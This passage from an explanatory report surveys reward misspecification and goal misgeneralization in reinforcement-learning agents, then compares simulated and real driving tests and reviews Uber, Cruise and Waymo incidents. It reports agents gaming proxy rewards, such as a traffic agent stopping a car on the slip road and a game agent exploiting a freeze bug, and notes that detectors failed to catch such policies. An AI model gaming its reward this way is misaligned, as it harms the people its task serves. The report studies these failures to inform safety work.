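| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The traffic setting shows how a sudden change can happen. The agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. For example, with 19 cars on the motorway and one joining, merging might hold all 20 to 80 km/h. If the joining car stops and the others travel at 100 km/h, the average rises to 95 km/h, but the person in the stopped car never arrives. An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

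Other measures of capability did not always give the same result as network size. When the Riverraid score gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on the same score first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same and reduced the true reward. More testing for infection in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect.

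Greater capability also helped in some cases. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points in the real game. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

Some of the failures are debatable, because some governments and patients would prefer what the larger networks did. In the epidemic setting, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and average restrictions low. The true reward penalized this because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the insulin setting, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured only monetary cost.

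Pan and colleagues also trained and tested their agents in the same simulators. Their experiments therefore show how strong agents behave when their score leaves something out, but do not measure the gap between simulation and reality. They support the worry about missing values, because in five of nine cases a stronger agent scored higher on the proxy but did worse on something it omitted. In most cases this happened even though the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together much of the time.

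Pan and colleagues found it difficult to catch the bad policies automatically. They tried detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector did worse than guessing, or only slightly better, on at least one of five tasks.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two systems with the same design and the same simulated score may behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training data and keep back for testing.

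For example, a lane-keeping network with an input for ice might compute its steering as 2 × offset + 0.5 × heading error + c × ice. If the simulated roads are always dry, the last term is always zero, so the value of c doesn't affect the score. Its value after training may depend on the random numbers used at the start. On an icy road, one trained network might steer sensibly while another with an identical test record leaves the lane.

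D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training models that varied only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers. They gave the models stress tests, which cover behaviour that the ordinary test does not. One kind compares a model's results across groups of people or cases, another changes the data in a specific way, such as adding noise to images, and a third alters one input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test behaved differently on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

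Underspecification makes copies of a model disagree, so a developer can detect it by training several. This would not reveal a flaw that every copy shares. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Those marks did help predict the answer in its data, so retraining would probably produce another classifier that used them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) builds on the idea of underspecification with a method that deliberately trains models to agree on the original data and differ elsewhere. It also warns that in an underspecified problem, a good result on new data may be an accident.

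Neither work tested agents acting in simulators, but the same reasoning applies to them. The careful and careless warehouse agents get the same parcel score for the same reason that the two steering networks get equal scores. Larger networks generally have more ways to fit the same data, but that does not show that they end up with worse ones.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

When training doesn't fully specify a goal, an agent's skill can hide the fact that it has learned the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly but usually ran past the coin to the end. The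 agent had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

The same pattern appeared in other tests. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. A third was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it often kept collecting them after it had more than it could use.

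A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. But the baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from better dodging.

Variety helped here too, but only in the right feature. The 100,000 levels differed in almost every way except the coin's position, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports separate experiments in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite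 a large area.

Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing the wrong goal skilfully may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilful agent can reach worse outcomes. This seems right for agents with many options, but for a car, an incompetent swerve can be just as deadly as a skilful one.

### Finding what the simulator merged

If a simulator leaves out a feature, different real situations look the same in it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies the errors this causes. For example, a dry road and an icy road might both appear as "clear road ahead", so the agent learns a single action for both. The paper proposes using the policy learned in the simulator and limited feedback from an oracle, a source that knows the right action in reality, to learn which simulated states are unsafe.

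One observation is rarely enough to reveal a blind spot. If a road that looks clear is icy 5% of the time, the agent's action there is right 95% of the time, and an overseer would have to watch 59 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The method therefore combines many observations of the same simulated state. It learns to predict blind spots instead of just retraining the policy, because retraining can't help an agent that can't tell ice from dry road.

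A later paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), uses an agent's actions to infer which features the agent is missing. Inferring them was harder when the agent often acted at random. When 30% of actions were random, a version of the method that did not account for them inferred blind spots that did not exist.

These methods suit narrow systems particularly well because an overseer can take control in the flagged situations and the system does not change from one day to the next. A flexible system might learn to recognise ice and remove the blind spot, but it might also start to behave differently in situations that the overseer had marked as safe.

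### More recent evidence and the missing experiment

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used agents that are tiny by 2026 standards, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Newer results are still mixed, with added abilities improving transfer but also introducing new kinds of failure. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that agents handled unfamiliar tasks better when they planned ahead and focused on the relevant parts of a situation. But Zhao also found that most agents that generate their own intermediate targets will pursue impossible ones. Adding a component that rejects such targets improved performance considerably.

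*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically behaved in unintended but harmless ways. It also lists several proposals to limit an agent's capability or optimisation as a safeguard. Yu and colleagues' restricted robot hands are a recent success for that approach, but OpenAI's hand succeeded with the opposite one, since its best policy had the longest training and the widest simulator variation. Yu and colleagues also varied their simulator, so variation alone does not guarantee that more training will help.

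Existing experiments leave the main question open because each varies either the system's capability or the setting, but not both. Pan and colleagues compared agents of different strengths but did not add back anything the simulator left out. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but did not compare a range of capability levels. The robot experiments changed the setting and measured success, but did not count unwanted behaviour separately.

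Researchers could settle this question by training agents at four or five levels of capability in the warehouse simulator without the walkway, with several copies at each level to allow for underspecification. They would then restore the walkway and the staff, along with other omitted actions, one at a time. They would let some copies keep learning and freeze the weights of others. They would record parcels and injuries separately, since a single score could hide the pattern. A weak agent might stay in the aisles and safely move 10 parcels an hour, while a stronger one might use the walkway, move 14 and injure people. An even stronger agent might slow down near staff, move 13 and hardly ever hurt anyone.

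They should also record when each agent first uses the walkway and how often it injures someone after that. Otherwise an agent that finds the walkway on its first day and uses it carefully could injure more people in total than a careless one that takes a month to find it. As in CoinRun, the results would need a baseline, such as a copy of each agent that cannot detect people. If stronger agents injure fewer people per hour on the walkway than those copies do, and the difference grows with capability, then capability is making them safer once they have found the walkway. If the agents and their copies injure people equally often, the stronger agents have only become better at finding it.

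## Do failures found in simulation recur on real vehicles?

A few research teams have directly compared the results of the same driving tests in a simulator and on a physical car. Their cars were a simpler case than the warehouse agent because the driving software no longer learned and could only steer, accelerate and brake, both in the simulator and on the track. The experiments therefore show how often a simulator is wrong about a car that has no new actions to discover.

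### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. The team built a detailed virtual copy of part of a Californian test site and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted. A run counted as a failure if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre, which happened in 2% of the versions.

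The team then chose seven versions to repeat at the real site, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two of the seven had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to versions that failed, and two had passed comfortably. The team made 23 runs in all.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Failed on the track | Passed on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 | 3 |
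| Passed, close to versions that failed | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Passed comfortably | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulator and the track agreed in 19 of the 23 runs (83%). Of the eight runs predicted to fail, three were safe on the track (38% false alarms). Of the 15 predicted to pass, one was unsafe (7% false confidence). In one of the six unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. It braked at first, then kept inching forward while the dummy stood still. The recordings suggest that Apollo had stopped detecting the dummy for at least a second. In four others, the likely cause was that Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In the remaining unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

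Results also varied a good deal between runs of the same version. In the case of false confidence, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation, but the same version passed in two other track runs. Another version gave closest distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation arose because somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Some of it probably came from Apollo. When the team fed the conditions recorded on the track back into the simulator, five supposedly identical simulations produced different paths, even though the simulator was deterministic. One run of each version would therefore not show whether the simulator was wrong or the car was unpredictable.

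The team chose which versions to test on the track, so the percentages do not describe the scene as a whole. They left out one group of simulated failures that their equipment could not easily reproduce, and they included far more failures than a random sample would. This matters because only about 26 of the 1,294 simulated versions failed. If 62.5% of those were real failures, the simulator found about 16. If just 1.3% of the other 1,268 versions would fail on the track, the simulator missed as many real failures as it found.

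Five successful comfortable passes cannot rule this out. A car that failed 45% of such runs would still have a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.3%, the team would need about 230 passes without a failure. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day making about 25 runs, so at that pace 230 runs with one pedestrian at one junction would take more than nine days.

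### A small car with spoiled images

Physical tests are much cheaper with a toy-sized car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steer using camera images. They used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track, and a simulated copy of both. In normal conditions all three networks drove 50 laps without a mistake in both the simulator and the real world, so the researchers made the task harder by altering the images as the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They also tried 12 adversarial attacks on each network. These attacks add a pattern to the images that is calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. Each of the 321 tests consisted of one lap in the simulator and one on the real track. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track, even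 if it recovered.

The team scored each test 0 for a pass or from 2 to 15 for a failure, depending on its severity. Nearly 60% of the tests had the same score in simulation and on the real car. In the corruption tests, the real car did worse in 27% of cases and the simulated car did worse in 15%.

The simulated car passed 88 of the 285 corruption tests and the real car passed 79, but they often passed different tests. Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, and the real car failed 25 of them, a false-confidence rate of 29%. The totals imply that about 16 of the simulated failures, or 8%, were false alarms, meaning the real car passed those tests. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, a developer who compared only the pass rates would have missed most of the disagreement.

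The adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. Of the 36 attacks, 32 made the simulated car fail. Ten of those 32 were harmless to the real car, a false-alarm rate of 31%, probably because noise in real camera images disrupts the calculated pattern. The real car also survived all four attacks that the simulated car had survived. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone, but four passes by the same network are weak evidence for that.

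Some of the disagreement may come from differences in training rather than from the simulator. The researchers trained separate copies of each network for the simulator and the real track, using 30 laps of human driving in each. D'Amour and colleagues found that even copies trained on the same data can differ on unfamiliar images. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a different environment and different training.

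In the same study, steering angles in normal driving were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the real car, but the cars' positions on the track were not. The real car took a more jagged path, perhaps because its motors respond with a delay that the simulator lacked. The researchers say that if they had recorded only steering, they would have wrongly concluded that behaviour transferred well.

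The team found a way to decide which simulated passes to check on the real car. They ran each simulated image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. The real car failed 21 of the 42 simulated passes with high variation, but only 4 of the 44 with low variation. Checking only the high-variation group would have roughly halved the physical testing and still caught 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed. But the method measures the network's uncertainty about simulated images, so it can't account for things that appear only in real ones.

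### Replacing one part of the simulator at a time

Neither experiment shows which part of the simulator caused the disagreements. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated this by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. They used a similar small car, with a camera and a depth sensor, in four arrangements:

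- In software simulation, a computer simulates the car, the room and the sensors.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives around a real room, but its driving software receives simulated images. Cameras at the corners of the track follow the car, and the simulator computes what it would see from the same position in a virtual room.
- In mixed-reality testing, the software receives images from the car's real camera with virtual obstacles drawn into them. The depth readings are mixed too, using whichever surface is closer at each point, real or virtual.
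- In real-world testing, the car, room, sensors and obstacles are all real.

The team tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images and had been trained on about 180,000 real images. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them with a separate program. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the number of failures in 110 runs.

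| Test | Driving system | Real world | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straights | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
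| Unfamiliar room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Software simulation matched the real failure rate in three of the six rows. With obstacles around the bend, it wrongly predicted that the camera network would fail and missed the modular system's crash, so a developer relying on it would have chosen the modular system. In the unfamiliar room, the camera network passed three times in simulation but failed three times on the real car. Mixed reality matched the real failure rate in all six rows, and the modular system hit an obstacle there at the same place as in reality.

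The vehicle-in-the-loop runs help explain why. The simulated car turned too tightly on left-hand bends, with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Putting a real car in the loop removed that error, but the camera network still failed all five runs at the bend. The main problem was the images, because the network had been trained on real ones and could not handle the simulated ones. On a standard measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1, the simulated views of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and the mixed-reality views scored 0.93.

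To test this explanation for the modular system, the researchers gave the path-planning program the true positions of the obstacles. It then passed all eight runs at the bend, both in software simulation and in reality, and the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The real car's crashes therefore came from its obstacle detection, and the fault had not shown up in simulation because the simulator supplied unrealistically clean sensor readings.

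Mixed reality did so well partly because only the obstacles were simulated. The unfamiliar room had a cluttered background and a different floor colour. The researchers had copied the floor and the lane markings into the simulator, but a real camera also records everything else in the room, including features that nobody thought to model. This is an advantage over improving the simulator one feature at a time.

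The method also leaves out physical collisions with virtual obstacles. The car can drive straight through them, so testers have to define what counts as a crash and what would have happened next. The method needs a real vehicle and a tracking system, so it can't replace millions of simulated runs. Virtual objects were also sometimes out of place. With two obstacles 160 centimetres away, the drawn outlines overlapped poorly with where the real objects appeared.

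The samples are also small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%, so the identical results for the modular system could be partly luck. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree, but they did not test either.

### Realism and verdicts

Most research on the gap between simulation and reality does not measure whether the two give the same test verdicts. In the 2026 mapping of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76% tried to reduce the gap and 94% reported some validation or measurement. But only 61 studies used metrics from more than one of four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Sensor comparisons appeared in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Only eight reported how often a system passed,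 failed or handed control back to a human. Four in five studies released no code, data or other material, which makes it hard for others to add the missing comparison.

A test can give the wrong verdict even when its images are realistic. An error in the image affects the verdict only if it changes what the car does enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the car is already braking at the last possible moment. An accurate vehicle model does not guarantee a correct verdict either. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs used a real car and still gave five false alarms out of five.

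Fremont's track runs show that the size of a simulation's error can be only weakly related to whether its pass or fail result holds on the track. In one run, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian was 9.6 metres greater than in simulation, and the car passed in both. In another, the distance was only 1.3 metres greater, but the car failed in simulation and passed on the track. Average error is therefore a poor guide to whether results will carry over, unless the tester also knows how close each case is to the pass/fail limit.

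Companies sometimes sum up a simulator's realism in a single score. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claimed in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on how closely the simulated truck's driving matched the real truck's in the same situations. This is more useful than a score for image realism because it measures what the truck does. But it isn't the probability that a truck that passes a test in simulation would also pass in reality, because the simulated truck could follow the real one almost perfectly for hours and differ only in the second before a collision. The score also covers only the situations that the company reproduced in both settings.

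Even a high rate of agreement between simulated and real verdicts can mislead. Suppose a real car would fail 20 of 1,000 tests. A simulator that passes the car every time would match the real verdict in 98% of tests but miss every failure. For this reason, the mapping study recommends benchmarks of paired runs that report all four counts: passed in both settings, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and passed only in reality. It also recommends separating routine cases from those near the limit. Such tables would usefully supplement the comparisons with physical tests that regulators already require.

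### What engineers say is missing

Practitioners have noticed the same problems. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. Participants said that simplified simulations may leave out objects or effects that matter on the road. They also thought that whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on its purpose. One that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route through traffic may be useless for testing how it sees, because lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce.

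The software on the vehicle can also differ from the software tested in simulation. Developers often have to compress a neural network to fit the vehicle's computer, and one participant said that the compressed version may behave differently. Another participant described critical failures that occur only now and then and do not recur when engineers recreate the conditions. Nobody interviewed had a good general solution to this problem. Such failures resemble the test-track case that failed once in three runs, and they mean that some apparent false alarms may be real faults that happened not to recur.

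The companies keep adding test scenarios, some from road recordings and others generated by AI tools. Participants worried that the generated scenarios may be unrealistic, and they had no established way to tell when a collection of scenarios was complete enough. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts and relied on what participants told them instead of inspecting the companies' tests. The interviews are good evidence that working engineers worry about omissions, but they don't show how often omissions cause failures.

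### Starting from the road

Matched experiments can't show how many dangerous situations the researchers missed, because each experiment begins with a situation that somebody thought to build. The researchers chose the hesitating pedestrian, the blurred images and the obstacles on the bend, then checked whether the simulator's results for them were right. The resulting error rate covers only those situations.

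Matched tests in simulation and on the track also tend to share a definition of failure, so closer agreement between them is no evidence that the definition covers everything that matters. Fremont and colleagues judged failure only by the car's distance from the pedestrian. A car that braked to a sudden stop would have passed both tests, even if the driver behind would have hit it on a busy road.

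To measure the rest, researchers would have to start from what happens on public roads, where nobody chooses the scenarios. Before releasing new driving software, a company would deposit its simulator, its list of scenarios and its predicted failure rates with an independent group. The group would then collect every collision and emergency stop, along with complaints from people outside the car, and try to rebuild each incident in the deposited simulator without adding anything to it. Each incident would fall into one of four classes:

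- The company had simulated the situation, and the simulator predicted the failure.
- The company had simulated it, and the simulator wrongly predicted a pass.
- The simulator contained everything needed, but nobody had run that situation.
- The simulator could not represent it, because an object, an action or a kind of harm was missing.

Existing matched experiments measure the relative frequency of the first two classes of incident. The share of incidents in the last class would be the first direct measurement of omissions. If none of 300 randomly chosen incidents fell into that class, the group could be 95% confident that the true share was below 1%. The group should also review a random sample of uneventful driving, because a list of incidents contains only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A reviewer might find that the cars regularly squeeze cyclists against the kerb without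 touching them.

The group would have to repeat the study after major updates, because new software may put the car in situations the old version avoided. Waymo's cars have probably driven far enough to record the incidents needed for a first attempt, but the company would have to let outsiders use its simulator and publish what they found.

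## What self-driving cars met on public roads

No company appears to have published such a study, but accident investigations and recall filings provide some of the same information. They trace incidents on public roads back to the design that produced them. They rarely include what the company had simulated beforehand, so they are better evidence of what the driving software lacked than of what the simulator lacked.

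### A pedestrian with no predicted path

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

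The software labelled each object, gave it a likely goal, such as continuing along its lane, and predicted its path from that goal and its earlier positions. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had kept recognising her as a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one. Instead, it kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased her earlier positions. Until just over a second before impact, the software treated her as standing still or travelling along a lane.

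The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. It had also ruled out full braking when full braking could not prevent a collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. By a simple calculation, it would have hit her at less than 30 km/h if the brakes had immediately applied the software's permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared.

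In the terms of the crossing example, the software lacked a state for a person intending to cross where there is no crossing. The car could brake hard, but the designers had chosen to restrict this, so the action was not missing. They relied on a human operator to brake, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, but it did not list simulation. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road where there was no crossing, and the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the company could have learned about such people without a better simulator.

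After the crash, Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency brake would have responded if Uber had not switched it off. In these simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber ran newer software through a reconstruction of the crash, and the simulated car braked in time. These tests show that a simulator can represent the crash once somebody knows about it. They are weak evidence of how a car would respond to another unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had already seen the case they were testing.

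By then Uber had changed its software to include crossing mid-road among pedestrians' possible goals. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it no longer delayed emergency braking. Volvo's own automatic braking system also stayed on. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h.

### A person under the car

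On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Pulling over was a safety feature meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision, and it misclassified this one as a side impact. Outside investigators, whose findings Cruise later published, added that a map error kept the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane. The software could have stayed put, but it had no state for a person trapped under the car.

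Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the investigators' timelines and notes that a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. One wheel slipped because her body resisted the car's movement. The slip eventually made the car stop, but the software still did not recognise her. Without the slip, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also thinks the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. About two seconds before the other car struck her, the software predicted paths for that car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The robotaxi could still have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the robotaxi to keep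 track of her through such an event. Koopman responds that other people will cause emergencies, and a robotaxi needs to respond reasonably to nearly all of them.

Neither Cruise's filing nor Koopman's timeline shows that an earlier simulation missed this fault. After the collision, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a tester would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. Simulation is by far the cheapest test for such a rare event, but it can't find the fault until someone thinks to simulate a person under the car.

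California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and installed an update that would have kept the car still.

### Stopping for a school bus and then moving off

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. The software already had features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how it predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as being in the bus's way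 and moved it to clear the road.

The car recognised the bus and was able to wait, so it had the right state and the right action. Its design also gave weight to waiting but ranked it below getting out of the way, which is closer to a wrongly weighted value than to a missing one. The older features had caused no such trouble until the new predictions were added, so a test of the previous release could have been entirely accurate for that release without showing how this one would behave.

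Waymo found the earliest known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of one car and that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo said in its filing that the update passed validation, but it did not describe the tests or mention simulation.

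In December Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that the company's cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, in a statement quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The company also refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

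The violations continued after that. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A simulator that reproduced the car's software perfectly could still have missed this failure, because the mistake came from the remote assistant.

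In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo saying it had received no citations since March, though schools were on holiday for part of that time. NHTSA has not yet said whether the later incidents share the original cause. Some may have come from wrong answers like the one in January.

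### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

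A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 9 arrive each minute, the staff can keep up. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 12 minutes. A simulation of one robotaxi at one dark junction would show a careful car behaving well. It would leave out how many other cars in the fleet are sending requests at the same moment, and the harm of delaying everyone behind a stationary car, including emergency crews.

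Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. Waymo said that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. It did not say whether it had ever simulated a larger one. A commentary hosted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

Waymo paused its service during the outage and then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the caution that Waymo introduced the confirmations to provide. Waymo can find out whether the cars needed that caution only through further driving.

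### The recalls of 2026

Waymo's cars had more problems in 2026. The table draws on Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (November).

| Recall | What the cars did | What Waymo or regulators did |
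|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May) | Slowed for standing water on faster roads but might not stop | Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and recalled 3,791 cars |
| Freeway construction zones (July) | Drove past ramp closure signs or between cones | Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated 3,871 cars in June |
| Closed freeway lanes (November) | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | California barred the cars from freeways and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide |
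| Junctions under manual control (November) | One car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly obstructed the officer | Waymo completed an update on 6 November |

Waymo's cars had trouble with ordinary things: floodwater, traffic cones and police officers. Its engineers can simulate much rarer situations, such as an elephant on the road. According to the July filing, the construction-zone failures happened because cars did not recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The filing does not specify whether Waymo had simulated such zones.

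Seven self-driving cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco area on 18 May. Robotaxis with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. A fault that a simulator misses is therefore present in the whole fleet.

A collision does not always mean that the simulator left something out. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened NHTSA's investigation, records one injury. The NTSB is also investigating. Until the two agencies report, the crash is not evidence about simulation either way.

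### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates, NPR reported. According to NHTSA, the cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week.

An analyst calculates such a figure by dividing the number of crashes of one type by the miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers. If human drivers would have had 100 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, a 91% reduction means that Waymo had 9. The result depends heavily on the comparison group, which should cover similar streets, because motorways and city centres produce different crashes, and must allow for minor collisions that human drivers never report. Serious injuries are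 harder to leave unreported, so they are a better basis for comparison. Even a fairly big error in the human rate would not eliminate a difference as large as 91%.

These are Waymo's own figures. NPR adds that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The two analyses may not be independent, since the journalist Timothy B. Lee runs the newsletter and has also written for Ars Technica.

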